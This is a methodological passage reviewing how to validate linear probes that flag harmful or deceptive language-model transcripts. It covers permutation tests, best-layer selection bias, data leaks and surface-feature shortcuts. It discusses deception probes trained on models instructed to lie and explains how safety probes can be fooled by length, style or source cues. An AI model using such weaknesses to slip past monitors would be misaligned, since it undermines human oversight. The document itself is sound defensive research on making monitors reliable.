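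The shortcut works only if the team chooses the folds, training samples, features and penalty without using the labels. Braun uses the labels to tune the penalty on part of the training data, so reusing that penalty for every shuffle could make the p-value too small. The team can avoid this by fixing the penalty in advance.

The shortcut doesn't work with balanced subsampling or class weighting, because both depend on which transcripts are positive. The team would have to run its permutation test on the unbalanced data and treat the balanced probe as a separate analysis.

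Stratified folds also depend on the labels. With a single fold assignment, the team can handle this by stratifying on the real labels and then shuffling only within folds. Every fold keeps its 8 positives, the matrix stays valid, and there are still about 10⁸⁰ possible arrangements. This doesn't work with ten seeds, because a shuffle that keeps 8 positives in every fold of one seed won't do so for the others. With several seeds, the team should instead assign folds without looking at the labels and compute the AUROC within folds, which removes the bias from unequal folds. With 40 positives in five random folds, the chance that at least one fold has no positives is less than one in a thousand.

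This shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression, because its scores aren't a weighted sum of the labels. Braun expects ridge and logistic probes to rank a model's layers similarly, but lists this as something still to check.

### Permutation controls on a hallucination signal

Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, use shuffled labels and varied class balance to argue that their signal isn't an artefact. They asked ten language models 200 factual questions, such as who won the Tour de France in 2020, and collected 150 answers per question from each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the answers as correct or hallucinated, and its labels matched human ones on 87.9% of a sample of 1,000. Ricco and colleagues dropped questions with fewer than five answers in either class, about 22% of the total.

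They turned each answer into a vector of 384 numbers representing its meaning. For each model and question, they measured the distances between pairs of correct answers and between pairs of hallucinated ones. They then calculated how much these two sets of distances differed, and repeated this with 100 shuffles of the labels within each question. On average across models, the real difference was larger than the mean shuffled difference for 87.6% of questions. The average difference was 1.02 with real labels and 0.34 with shuffled ones.

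This is good evidence that correct and hallucinated answers to the same question have different spreads. If they didn't, only about half the questions should exceed their shuffled mean. It is right to shuffle only within questions because the answers to one question are independent samples from the model. This also keeps the class sizes the same, which rules out imbalance as the cause. However, a question can exceed its shuffled mean with a p-value of 0.4, so exceeding it doesn't show significance. Ricco and colleagues report no permutation p-values for individual questions.

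The evidence from varied class balance is weaker because the share of correct answers differed between questions but was not varied experimentally. Questions with few correct answers are also harder, so the effects of class balance and difficulty can't be told apart. Ricco and colleagues could have separated them by subsampling the answers to each question to several class ratios.

They didn't run the shuffles on their classifier, which learns from two-thirds of the answers to a question and labels the rest. Averaged over 20 splits per question, its accuracy was 87.2% and its F1 was 90.7%. But most answers were hallucinated, so a classifier that labels every answer "hallucinated" would also score well. The table gives that classifier's F1, calculated from each model's average share of hallucinated answers.

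| Model | Accuracy, always "hallucinated" | Accuracy, real classifier | F1, always "hallucinated" | F1, real classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 87.6% | 86.8% | 93% | 92.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.9% | 86.1% | 92% | 91.5% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 86.9% | 92.5% | 93% | 95.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 66.4% | 85.2% | 80% | 84.0% |
| Average of all ten | 80.9% | 87.2% | 89% | 90.7% |

The classifier clearly learned something about Phi-4's answers, but for Mistral it did slightly worse than no classifier. An F1 above 90% therefore comes mostly from the class ratio. The 20 splits don't change this, since they all divide the same 150 answers.

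To test the classifier properly, Ricco and colleagues would need to shuffle the labels within each question, refit the classifier on all 20 splits, and compare the mean AUROC over questions with the means from the shuffled labels. With 1,000 shuffles, this would take about 3 million small fits per model.

Even a significant result wouldn't show why the two kinds of answer differ. Ricco and colleagues suggest that the model has the right knowledge but sometimes fails to retrieve it. A simpler explanation is that correct answers to a question all name the same cyclist, while wrong answers can name many different ones, so the correct answers are more alike whatever caused the mistakes.

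## Correcting for the choice of the best layer, model or seed

The checks so far apply to a probe that the team chose before looking at any scores. In practice, the team would probably train a probe at each of the language model's layers, say 30 of them, and report the highest AUROC. That score will usually be too high, even if each of the 30 AUROCs is unbiased on its own, because the best probe's lead is partly luck. Picking the best of several models or classifier types has the same effect. So does picking the best seed, which would add about 0.03 to the AUROC with ten seeds and a standard deviation of 0.02 between them.

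### How much the best score overstates

If a number of independent probes have no signal, the expected AUROC of the best one is about

0.5 + c × standard error

where c is the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. For 30 draws, c is 2.04. With the running example's standard error of 0.046, the best of 30 useless probes therefore has an expected AUROC of 0.59.

| Positives | Negatives | One useless probe | Best of 10 | Best of 30 | Best of 100 |
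| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 1,960 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 392 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Having few positives makes the problem worse because it increases the standard error. With 1,000 positives, a team that tried 100 useless probes would expect a best score of only 0.53. With 8 positives, it would expect 0.66 after trying ten.

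Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their AUROCs tend to rise and fall together, and choosing the best layer inflates the AUROC less. If every pair of AUROCs has correlation r, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). With a correlation of 0.8, the best of 30 useless probes has an expected AUROC of 0.54 instead of 0.59.

Correlation between probes does less to prevent false positives, because the best score varies more between datasets when the probes are correlated. A single useless probe exceeds an AUROC of 0.576 about 5% of the time. For the best of 30 useless probes, that 5% threshold rises to 0.635 if the probes are independent and 0.612 if their correlation is 0.8. An AUROC of 0.62 has a p-value of 0.005 for a probe chosen in advance. If it is the best of 30, the p-value is 0.13 with independent probes and 0.03 with correlated ones.

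Choosing the best probe also inflates the AUROC when there is real signal. If all 30 probes have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.035, the highest measured AUROC will average about 0.87 if the estimates are independent and 0.83 if their correlation is 0.8. The inflation nearly disappears if one layer is much better than the rest, because the team will then pick that layer regardless of sampling error.

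### A thousand equally good classifiers

*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) studies this effect in machine-learning competitions, where the highest score on a shared test set becomes the new state of the art. The title refers to a contest to predict 20 flips of a fair coin. A single contestant has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 flips right. With 1,000 independent contestants, the chance that at least one does so is 18%.

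Møllersen and Holsbø's AUROC simulation uses 1,000 independent classifiers, each with a true AUROC of 0.90, and 3,000 test cases, of which 51 are positive, about as many as in the running example. They drew the scores of each class from a normal distribution, computed the classifiers' AUROCs and kept the highest. Over many repetitions, the highest AUROC averaged 0.956, and 95% of the values lay between 0.949 and 0.966. On new data, the selected classifier would average 0.90, like all the others.

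The inflation was much smaller for accuracy. When the 1,000 classifiers each had a true accuracy of 90%, the best one averaged 91.7% on 3,000 cases. Møllersen and Holsbø attribute the difference partly to the small number of positives. With 51 positives, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.021, compared with about 0.005 for an accuracy of 90% on 3,000 cases.

The AUROC simulation leaves out correlation between classifiers, so 0.956 is probably too high for a real contest. In the accuracy simulations, a correlation of 0.36 between classifiers lowered the expected best score from 91.7% to 91.4%. Also letting the true accuracies differ lowered it to 91.0%. But correlation alone hardly changed the upper end of the 95% interval, which stayed at about 92.1%.

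Møllersen and Holsbø also propose a correction for published results that nobody can rerun. They shrink all the contestants' scores towards a common value, then simulate a contest in which the shrunken scores are the true ones. They adjust the common value until the simulated winner scores as well, on average, as the real one did. In a contest to detect melanoma, where fewer than 2% of the images were positive, the winning AUROC was 0.949 and the corrected estimate was 0.899.

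That correction is only a rough guide. It assumes that the classifiers are independent, which they acknowledge exaggerates the inflation. But when they simulated independent classifiers with a true accuracy of 90%, the corrected estimate was still too high, at 91.3%.

### Shuffled probes on medical questions

Choosing the best layer also affects which shuffled-label scores a team should compare against. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. They paired each of 500 questions with one correct and one incorrect answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite them in textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial styles.

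They trained the probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions, using every second layer of four open-weight language models, which gave 13 to 17 probes per model. They tested each probe on the other 100 questions in all four styles. For each model and style, they reported the layer with the highest AUROC on that same test set, which biases the reported scores upward.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto also shuffled the training labels and retrained the probes. The shuffled AUROCs averaged 0.488 over all layers, which they cite as confirmation that the probes detect correctness. But this average is the wrong comparison for the best layer's AUROC, because it doesn't involve choosing a layer.

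The right comparison is the highest AUROC that any layer reaches with shuffled labels, for the same model and style. Across the 16 combinations, these AUROCs ranged from 0.497 to 0.622 and averaged 0.557. With 100 examples of each class, the best of 15 independent useless probes would average about 0.57, so picking the best layer is enough to explain the higher values.

| Style of the test questions | Best layer, real labels | Best layer, shuffled labels | Difference |
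| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textbook | 0.775 | 0.539 | 0.236 |
| Patient | 0.728 | 0.553 | 0.175 |
| Colloquial | 0.696 | 0.558 | 0.138 |
| Clinical note | 0.631 | 0.578 | 0.053 |

The table shows averages over the four language models. In the appendix on the shuffled probes, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto give the real AUROCs as 0.71 to 0.77, which doesn't match the range in their main results.

The highest shuffled AUROC, 0.622, is the best of 240 scores (60 layers across the four models, each tested in four styles). It is the right comparison for 0.802, the highest real AUROC among the same 16 model-style combinations, but it is too strict for a typical combination.

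They don't say how many shuffles they ran, and they report only one shuffled AUROC for each combination, without a spread or a p-value. On textbook questions this hardly matters, because a difference of 0.236 is nearly six times the null standard error of 0.041. On clinical notes, the real AUROC was higher than the shuffled one for all four models, but only by 0.03 to 0.07. A team would need the full distribution of best shuffled AUROCs to tell whether that could be luck.

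The clinical-note comparison is also uncertain because the appendix doesn't specify which test set the shuffled scores come from. An earlier version of the analysis tested this style on all 500 questions, including those whose textbook versions were in the training data. The real AUROC on that set was 0.704, which would make the difference 0.13 if the shuffled scores also came from it.

When Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto also chose each model's layer by its AUROC on textbook questions alone, the average drop from textbook questions to the other styles grew from 0.095 to 0.160. Choosing the layer separately for each style had therefore raised the AUROCs on those styles by about 0.065. Some of this gain may be real, since different layers may suit different styles, but some of it is selection bias.

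### What the remedies require

The next table compares four remedies for the running example, with 30 candidate layers and five folds. The team sets aside a quarter of the transcripts for the final test set.

| Remedy | Removes the inflation from the AUROC? | Positives used to test the probe | Fits for the AUROC | Extra fits for 1,000 shuffles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max-statistic test | No | 40 | 150 | 150,000 |
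| Nested cross-validation | Yes | 40 | 605 | 605,000 |
| Layer fixed in advance | Yes | 40 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Final test set | Yes | 10 | 151 | None |

On a final test set, the chosen probe is already fixed, so the team can shuffle the test labels without retraining any probes.

### The max-statistic permutation test

The max-statistic test treats the search for the best layer as part of the analysis and repeats it in every shuffle.

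1. Cross-validate a probe at each of the 30 layers with the real labels, and record the highest AUROC.
2. Shuffle the labels once.
3. Cross-validate all 30 probes again with these shuffled labels, and record the highest AUROC, whichever layer it comes from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled maxima.
5. Compute the p-value as in the ordinary label-permutation test, with the maxima in place of single AUROCs.

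All 30 layers must use the same shuffled labels in each repetition. This preserves the correlation between layers, so the team doesn't need to estimate it. If each layer had its own shuffle, the probes' scores would be independent and the maxima would be too high. With a true correlation of 0.8, separate shuffles would give an AUROC of 0.62 a p-value of 0.13 instead of 0.03.

The test uses every positive for both training and testing, but searching over candidates reduces its power. Suppose one layer has a true AUROC of 0.62 and the others have no signal. If the team had chosen that layer in advance, its result would be significant at the 5% level about 84% of the time. As one of 30 candidates, it would pass the higher threshold 57% of the time if the probes had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and 37% of the time if they were independent.

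Bohland, Saperstein and colleagues (2012), in *Network, Anatomical, and Non-Imaging Measures for the Prediction of ADHD Diagnosis*, considered permutation testing for a whole table of results but judged that it would take too much computation. The table had 39 AUROCs on a separate test set, one for each combination of three feature-ranking methods and 13 feature counts. They ran 100 shuffles and reported only the mean AUROC and its standard error for each entry.

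If each of those shuffles covered the whole table, Bohland and colleagues already had the data for a max-statistic test. They could have kept the highest entry from each shuffle and computed a valid p-value as low as 1/101, or 0.0099. The test would have been informative because the best of their 39 results was only about two standard deviations above its null mean. Its test AUROC was 0.79, and the shuffled mean for that entry was 0.596 with a standard error of 0.010, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.10 for single shuffles. However, they shuffled only the training labels, which can make the null distribution too wide.

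Their shuffled test means ranged from 0.52 to 0.60, so the entries with higher means would usually produce the maximum shuffled score, making a signal in the others harder to detect. A team can avoid this by expressing each AUROC as the number of standard deviations above its own shuffled mean before taking the maximum.

The max-statistic test corrects the p-value because the real and shuffled maxima come from the same search. It doesn't correct the AUROC, because the reported score is still the highest of 30. If every layer has a true AUROC of 0.80, the team might report 0.87 with a p-value of 0.001. The p-value would be valid evidence of a signal, but the AUROC would be 0.07 too high.

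Subtracting the inflation found in the shuffles wouldn't correct the AUROC either. The best of 30 useless probes exceeds 0.5 by 0.09 on average. But if one layer has a true AUROC of 0.80 and the rest are near 0.5, the team will almost always pick the good layer and get an unbiased score. Subtracting 0.09 would then wrongly lower that score to 0.71.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation corrects the AUROC by choosing the layer without using the transcripts on which it will be tested. In the running example, the team would do the following.

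1. Set aside one of the five outer folds, with 8 positives.
2. Divide the other 1,600 transcripts, with 32 positives, into four inner folds. Cross-validate all 30 layers on them and choose the layer with the highest AUROC.
3. Train a probe at that layer on all 1,600 transcripts and score the outer fold.
4. Repeat for the other outer folds and average the five AUROCs.

The inner scores are still inflated, but the team uses them only to choose the layer. The outer AUROC estimates how well the whole procedure works, including its choice of layer. Different outer folds may choose different layers, so the average AUROC doesn't describe any particular layer.

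With few positives, the main drawback is a less reliable choice of layer. The inner probes train on only 24 positives, and the comparison between layers uses only 32. The procedure may therefore pick a worse layer than the team would choose with all 40, and the outer AUROC correctly includes any resulting loss in performance.

In *Spectral and Directed Connectivity EEG Markers for Classifying Alzheimer’s Disease, Frontotemporal Dementia*, Šverko, Vlahinić and colleagues (2026) used nested cross-validation on brain recordings from 88 people. They used the inner folds to choose how many features to keep and how strongly to regularise the classifier. They repeated the whole procedure on 1,000 sets of shuffled labels, choosing from fewer settings to save computation.

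In two binary comparisons, balanced accuracy on shuffled labels averaged 0.500 and 0.501, as it should with nested cross-validation, because settings chosen within the training data have no advantage on shuffled test data. With the true labels, the classifier distinguished dementia patients from healthy people with a balanced accuracy of 0.710 (p = 0.001). It reached 0.548 (p = 0.270) when distinguishing 36 people with Alzheimer's disease from 23 with frontotemporal dementia.

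The second comparison reached 0.584 with the full choice of settings. Šverko and colleagues rightly tested the 0.548 from the smaller choice instead, because the shuffled runs also used the smaller choice. But they also picked the best of three feature sets by its outer score and didn't repeat that choice in the shuffled runs. Multiplying the p-values by three is a safe correction, and the first result remains significant at 0.003.

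### Fixing the layer or keeping a final test set

Fixing the layer in advance uses up no positives and needs the least computation. The team could choose a layer that worked for a similar behaviour with plentiful examples, or one that earlier research recommends. However, that layer may work poorly for the new behaviour.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto fixed the layer when they tested their probes on other sets of medical questions. On a set of 500 questions, the AUROC averaged 0.653 at the fixed layers and 0.669 when they chose the layer for that set. On a set of 100 questions, the figures were 0.559 and 0.589. Selection bias would produce a larger gain on the smaller set, as seen here, although the sets also differed in content. The researchers also found that a median of eight layers had confidence intervals overlapping that of the best layer. With so many similar layers, fixing the layer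 may reduce the AUROC only slightly, and which layer scores highest is mostly due to chance.

A final test set works only if the team chooses one probe first and then scores it once. If the team scores all 30 probes on it and reports the best score, that score is inflated again, as in Møllersen and Holsbø's simulated contests, where no classifier had seen the test data before. Having few positives also makes the estimate imprecise. With 10 of the 40 positives set aside, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the 95% interval runs from 0.66 to 0.94. Setting aside 20 narrows the interval to between 0.70 and 0.90 but leaves only 20 positives for training and choosing the layer.

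## Shortcuts and leaks that survive the checks

Suppose the team chose its layer in advance, kept related transcripts together, and got an AUROC of 0.80 with a p-value of 0.001. The activations are almost certainly related to the labels, but the relationship may have nothing to do with harm. The probe may have learned a shortcut, such as transcript length, or information about the held-out labels may have leaked into the data. Both problems can remain undetected after shuffling the labels, balancing the classes and changing the seed.

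### How a length shortcut passes all three checks

Suppose harmful transcripts tend to be longer than harmless ones, and the probe detects only length. If the logarithm of length is normally distributed in each class, and the mean for harmful transcripts is 1.2 standard deviations higher, the probe's AUROC is 0.80.

After a shuffle, the 40 transcripts labelled harmful are on average about as long as the others, so the shuffled AUROCs centre on 0.5 and the p-value from 1,000 shuffles is 0.001. The test correctly rejects independence, because the activations reflect length and length is correlated with the original labels.

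Random balancing and new seeds don't help either, because the harmful transcripts are still longer in every subsample and every split.

Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, ran two of these checks on a linear probe that predicted which dataset a brain recording came from. One dataset had 88 people and the other had 1,187 recordings from a hospital in Seoul. Five pretrained neural networks turned the recordings into vectors, and the probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the vectors from every network. With shuffled labels, the average AUROCs were between 0.488 and 0.506. With ten balanced draws of 88 from each dataset, the AUROC stayed at 1.000.

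Zare rightly concludes that class imbalance doesn't explain the perfect score. But if a researcher had taken all the patients from one dataset and all the healthy people from the other, the same probe would have looked like a perfect diagnostic test and passed both checks. Cleaning the data might not have helped, since for one network the AUROC was still 0.999 after Zare restricted both datasets to the same frequency range and rescaled every segment.

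### Leaks before and after the shuffle

Shuffling the labels exposes a leak only if the faulty step runs again afterward. The step then leaks the shuffled labels, and the shuffled AUROCs rise. If the step ran only before the shuffle, it leaked the true labels, which no longer match the shuffled ones, so the shuffled AUROCs stay near 0.5.

Suppose the activations are pure noise. To balance the classes, the team makes 49 copies of each harmful transcript, which gives 1,960 harmful and 1,960 harmless rows, and then splits the rows into five random folds. Almost every held-out harmful row has identical copies in the training data, so a nearest-neighbour classifier has an AUROC of about 1.00. If the team shuffles the 3,920 labels, copies of the same transcript get different labels. The training copies no longer reveal the held-out label, so the shuffled AUROCs average about 0.5 and the AUROC produced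 by the leak looks highly significant.

Suppose the team instead shuffles the original 2,000 labels and then copies the 40 transcripts that are now labelled harmful. All copies of a transcript share a label again, so the shuffled AUROCs are also about 1.00 and the p-value is close to 1. The remedy is to split the data first and copy transcripts only within the training folds.

Copies that were in the data from the start are harder to catch. Suppose the 40 harmful transcripts are 20 transcripts that the team collected twice, while every harmless one is unique. With five random folds, a transcript's copy lands in a different fold about 80% of the time, so a nearest-neighbour classifier has an AUROC of about 0.9 even when the features are noise. Shuffling labels by row can give the two copies different labels. Shuffling by content keeps their labels the same, but gives most of the harmful labels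 to transcripts that have no copy. Both methods therefore produce shuffled AUROCs near 0.5.

This kind of duplication is common when researchers merge public datasets. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) combined collections of malicious "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that users install to extend an AI agent. The 8,414 malicious records contained only 7,562 different texts, so about 10% were exact repeats. After further cleaning, 34 texts counted as malicious in one place and benign in another. Comparing the texts directly finds such problems without a shuffle.

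Feature selection follows the same rule as copying, as in the earlier example of picking 20 noise features with all the labels. Repeating the selection after every shuffle makes the p-value valid but leaves the reported AUROC inflated. To correct the AUROC, the team has to select features within the training folds.

Ordinary label shuffling can't detect a marker in the text that reveals the label. For example, reviewers may have added a note to the harmful transcripts, or all the harmful transcripts may begin with a system prompt that the harmless ones lack. Shuffling the labels leaves the marker in place, so the shuffled AUROCs are near 0.5 while the real one is 1.00. The team can't rerun the step that created the marker, because it happened before the data reached the pipeline.

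| Leak, with activations that are otherwise noise | Real AUROC | Shuffled AUROC if the faulty step ran once | Shuffled AUROC if it runs after each shuffle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful transcripts copied before splitting | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Features selected with all labels | Just over 0.9 | 0.5 | Just over 0.9 |
| 20 harmful transcripts collected twice | About 0.9 | 0.5 | Not possible |
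| Marker of the label in the text | 1.00 | 0.5 | Not possible |

If the team suspects a particular marker, it can delete that marker from every transcript and score the transcripts again. For comparison, it should also score copies with random passages of the same length deleted instead, since any deletion may lower the score a little. A fall from 1.00 to 0.5 only when the marker is deleted would show that the classifier relies on the marker.

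*PRAISE* (Achterweust, Groot Nibbelink and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow that helps scientists without programming experience use published AI models. When a score is higher than expected, the paper recommends shuffling the training labels and retraining. The AUROC should then approach 0.5, and a much higher value may point to leakage or another error. This advice is sound, but a shuffled AUROC near 0.5 does not rule out leakage, because all four leaks in the table can produce a shuffled average of 0.5.

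Reading the code was more useful in their own case study. Three chemistry students and their tutor were using a model that predicts which substances an enzyme acts on, and they suspected that validation data had leaked into its training. They read the code and found that the developers had used the test set only once. The developers had retrained their models on the combined training and validation data before the final test, which is common practice. When the students trained on the training data alone, the AUROC stayed at 0.95 and the Matthews correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.74. They attributed the fall to having less training data.

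Achterweust and colleagues also recommend splitting the data before any preprocessing, keeping identical or closely related records in the same subset, using the validation set only for tuning and early stopping, and using the test set once. Following this checklist would prevent the copying and feature-selection leaks, but not the marker in the text.

### Surface-feature baselines

A team can look for shortcuts by training a second classifier on superficial features alone, such as length, source or word counts, using the same folds as the probe. If this baseline does about as well as the probe, the team has no evidence that the activations add anything.

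Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, did this for probes that detect malicious prompts. They trained the probes on last-token activations from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Each training set combined one collection of malicious prompts with one of benign prompts, and they cut larger collections to 500 examples to make the classes more balanced. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate, usually above 95%.

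The probes could have reached similar accuracy to a word counter without relying on the same words. A word counter can also be accurate for good reasons, because malicious requests often contain words that are real evidence of malice. Wang, Wei and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts while keeping their grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The cleaned prompts were benign, but the probes still flagged most of them as malicious, with an accuracy of only 8% to 37%.

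When GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts without changing their harmless meaning, accuracy on the two collections tested rose to between 83% and 100%. The original phrasing had therefore caused many of the false alarms. Dangerous-sounding words also caused them, with a false-positive rate of 40% to 80% on harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

These figures depend on the probes' thresholds. A probe could give every harmful prompt a higher score than its cleaned version and still flag both. An AUROC comparing the original prompts with the cleaned ones would show whether the probes had also learned something about harm. The rewording result could also have arisen because GPT-4o made the cleaned prompts resemble that experiment's benign training prompts, which came from Alpaca, a collection largely written by a language model. The probes would then have learned the style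 of a source, which is still a shortcut.

A baseline tests only the features that the researcher gives it. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 to distinguish honest from deceptive answers. In one dataset, system prompts told the model to answer either honestly or falsely. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998, while a classifier based on word counts scored between 0.48 and 0.56. This gap seems to rule out a surface shortcut.

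In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model may have given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 1.000 on examples where the model lied and 0.998 on the others. Kumar concludes that the probe detects the model's state under a deceptive prompt, which might reflect an intention to deceive or just the prompt itself. The word-count classifier presumably didn't see the system prompts, because their wording would have separated the classes easily. Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best one to avoid picking up the prompts, but later layers can also carry information about them.

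An untrained network is another baseline. Zare compared a network pretrained on brain recordings with copies that had the same architecture but random weights. For seizure detection, a probe had an AUROC of 0.793 with the pretrained network and 0.691 with the random ones. For distinguishing healthy people from those with mild cognitive impairment or dementia, the random networks did better, with 0.667 against 0.570. A safety team could run the same comparison by extracting activations from a language model with random weights. If a probe works almost as well on those activations, little of its performance depends on what the model learned in training.

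The comparison with a baseline also needs a measure of uncertainty. Zare's seizure probe passed a label-permutation test, with an average AUROC of 0.502 on shuffled labels and p = 0.0099, the smallest value 100 shuffles allow. But decision trees trained on standard measures of brain activity had an AUROC of 0.739. With 23 patients, the 95% interval for the probe's advantage ran from −0.004 to 0.112, so the probe may not have been better than the trees.

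### Why subtracting the baseline's score is unreliable

Subtracting the baseline's AUROC from the probe's can understate the real signal, because AUROCs aren't additive. Suppose length alone gives an AUROC of 0.70 and real evidence of harm alone also gives 0.70. If the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance within each class, a probe that combines them has an AUROC of 0.77. Subtracting the baseline leaves 0.07, although the real evidence alone gives an AUROC 0.20 above chance.

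The opposite error is also possible. A probe may detect length or writing style from the activations more accurately than the baseline does from a few hand-picked features. The probe's advantage over the baseline would then look like real signal, even though it comes only from detecting the shortcut more accurately.

Braun encountered this problem when testing whether a language model had already seen a benchmark's questions. A probe compares the model's activations on the suspect questions with those on questions it hasn't seen. The two sets may differ in topic or style, and on some popular test sets a classifier with no access to the model can tell them apart because the unseen texts were written later. Braun reports that an earlier probing method had an AUROC of 0.698 on one such test set, but only 0.540 and 0.519 on models that researchers had deliberately trained on part of a benchmark,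 where the dates didn't differ.

Braun first subtracted the accuracy of a classifier that used surface differences. In simulations without contamination, this gave false positives in 3% to 99% of cases, depending on how many surface controls the analyst had included. The revised method compares accuracy across the model's layers, because surface differences should already be visible at the first layer, while memorisation should appear deeper in the network.

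But surface differences can also become easier to detect in deeper layers. In a simulation where this happened, a version of the method that assumed they stayed constant wrongly found contamination in 72% of uncontaminated cases. Braun therefore subtracts a placebo profile, obtained by comparing sets of questions that are about as easy to tell apart but don't differ in whether the model has seen them. On real models, the placebo's accuracy varied by up to 29 percentage points between layers. It varied most where the surface difference was largest, so the correction was largest where it was most needed. Noise in this correction undid the paper's only significant result.

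Braun also reads the activations before the answer appears. A probe that read them afterwards could detect whether the model gave the answer a high probability, which depends on how well the model has learned the material as well as on whether it has seen the question. A safety team that wants to predict harmful actions has a similar problem if it reads the activations after the action, because the probe may only be recognising text that describes the action.

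### Matching and shuffling within sources

Matched subsampling is safer. The team picks harmless transcripts that resemble the harmful ones in the suspected shortcut, instead of drawing them at random.

1. Choose the features to match, such as length and source.
2. For each held-out harmful transcript, draw four held-out harmless ones from the same source and of about the same length.
3. Using the existing scores, count how often the harmful transcript scores higher than its own matches.
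4. Repeat with new draws, and average the results.

A probe that detects only length and source would have an AUROC of about 0.5 on transcripts matched for both. Suppose instead that a probe's score is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance. Length differs between the classes by 1.2 standard deviations, and real evidence of harm differs by 0.6. The ordinary AUROC is 0.82. Comparing each harmful transcript only with matches of the same length gives 0.66, the same as using the real evidence alone. Pooling all the matched transcripts into one AUROC would give 0.62, because differences in length between the matched groups would still add noise.

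Matching is easier when there are many harmless transcripts to choose from. With four matches for each of the 40 harmful transcripts, a useless scorer's result has a standard error of 0.056, compared with 0.079 with one match each. If the team had already discarded harmless transcripts at random to balance the classes, it might not have enough long ones left to match.

The team can also fit a new probe on training data matched for length, so that length does little to predict the label. This tests whether a probe could detect harm without the shortcut, while the matched test shows how much the existing probe relies on it.

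A matched comparison sometimes supports the original result. Zare took the seizure-free segments from the same recordings as the seizures, so the probe couldn't succeed by telling recordings apart. In a second implementation, the AUROC was 0.798 with this matching and 0.787 when the seizure-free segments came from all available recordings. Differences between recordings therefore hadn't inflated the score.

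To compute a p-value, the team can restrict label shuffling to within each source or matched group. A probe that detects only the source then gets the same AUROC on every shuffle, like the classifier that detected only which program a person was reading, so the probe's p-value is 1.

Matching and shuffling labels within a source both fail if all the harmful transcripts come from one source and all the harmless ones from another. No harmless transcript matches a harmful one, and shuffling changes nothing because every label in a source is the same, so the team has to collect both kinds of transcript from the same source. Matching also leaves in place any shortcut the team didn't measure. It can remove real evidence too, since some harmful tasks may be long because they take many steps. But a probe that relied on length would still miss short attacks and flag long, harmless tasks.

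### Testing on unseen sources

In a source-disjoint test, the team trains the classifier on some sources and tests it on others. This can reveal a shortcut the team hasn't identified, as long as the shortcut doesn't work in the new sources.

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained three text classifiers on their collection of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills. The best one used weighted word counts. They measured its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, under three ways of splitting the data.

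| Split | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Random | 0.932 |
| Malicious skills with similar text kept together | 0.916 |
| Three sources held out for testing | 0.665 |

Keeping similar malicious skills together hardly lowered the score, so near-copies explain little of the drop on unseen sources. The classifier still caught 95.6% of malicious skills from those sources, but its false-positive rate rose from 9.4% to 62.4%. It had apparently learned to recognise the benign skills of particular sources and treated unfamiliar ones as malicious. A single source contributed 293 of the 340 false positives, though it also contributed most of the benign test skills.

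Class imbalance was a plausible alternative explanation because malicious skills outnumber benign ones by more than three to one. When Wang, Liu and colleagues balanced the classes, the false-positive rate fell to 43.3% and macro-F1 rose to 0.710. Balancing recovered only about a sixth of the loss. Even this improvement may come from a shifted threshold rather than better ranking, since, judging from the reported figures, the share of malicious skills caught fell from 95.6% to roughly 85%.

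Unfamiliar sources can also make a classifier miss harmful examples. Wang, Wei and colleagues tested their probes on malicious prompts from two new collections and caught 0% to 43% of them. The probes were still correct on 79% to 95% of benign prompts from a new source.

A classifier may perform worse on new sources because it used a shortcut or because real evidence takes a different form there. Kumar trained deception probes on three datasets covering false answers, deceptive roleplay, and statements that contradict the model's own beliefs. Each probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on its own dataset, but between 0.147 and 0.874 on the other two. A score of 0.147 means the ranking was mostly reversed. Kumar argues that models represent different kinds of deception differently, but shortcuts specific to each dataset could produce the same pattern.

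More varied training data can also help. Kumar's probes did much worse when the model wrote in unusual styles, such as a pirate's. Adding four such styles to the training data brought the average AUROC on four other styles to between 0.979 and 0.983. However, the deceptive examples still came from instructing the model to lie, so the probes could have been detecting the instruction.

### Control tasks

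A probe can also score well because it is flexible enough to memorise its inputs. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this. Suppose a probe predicts the part of speech of each word in a sentence. The control task gives every distinct word a random category, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The probe can succeed only by memorising each word's category. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

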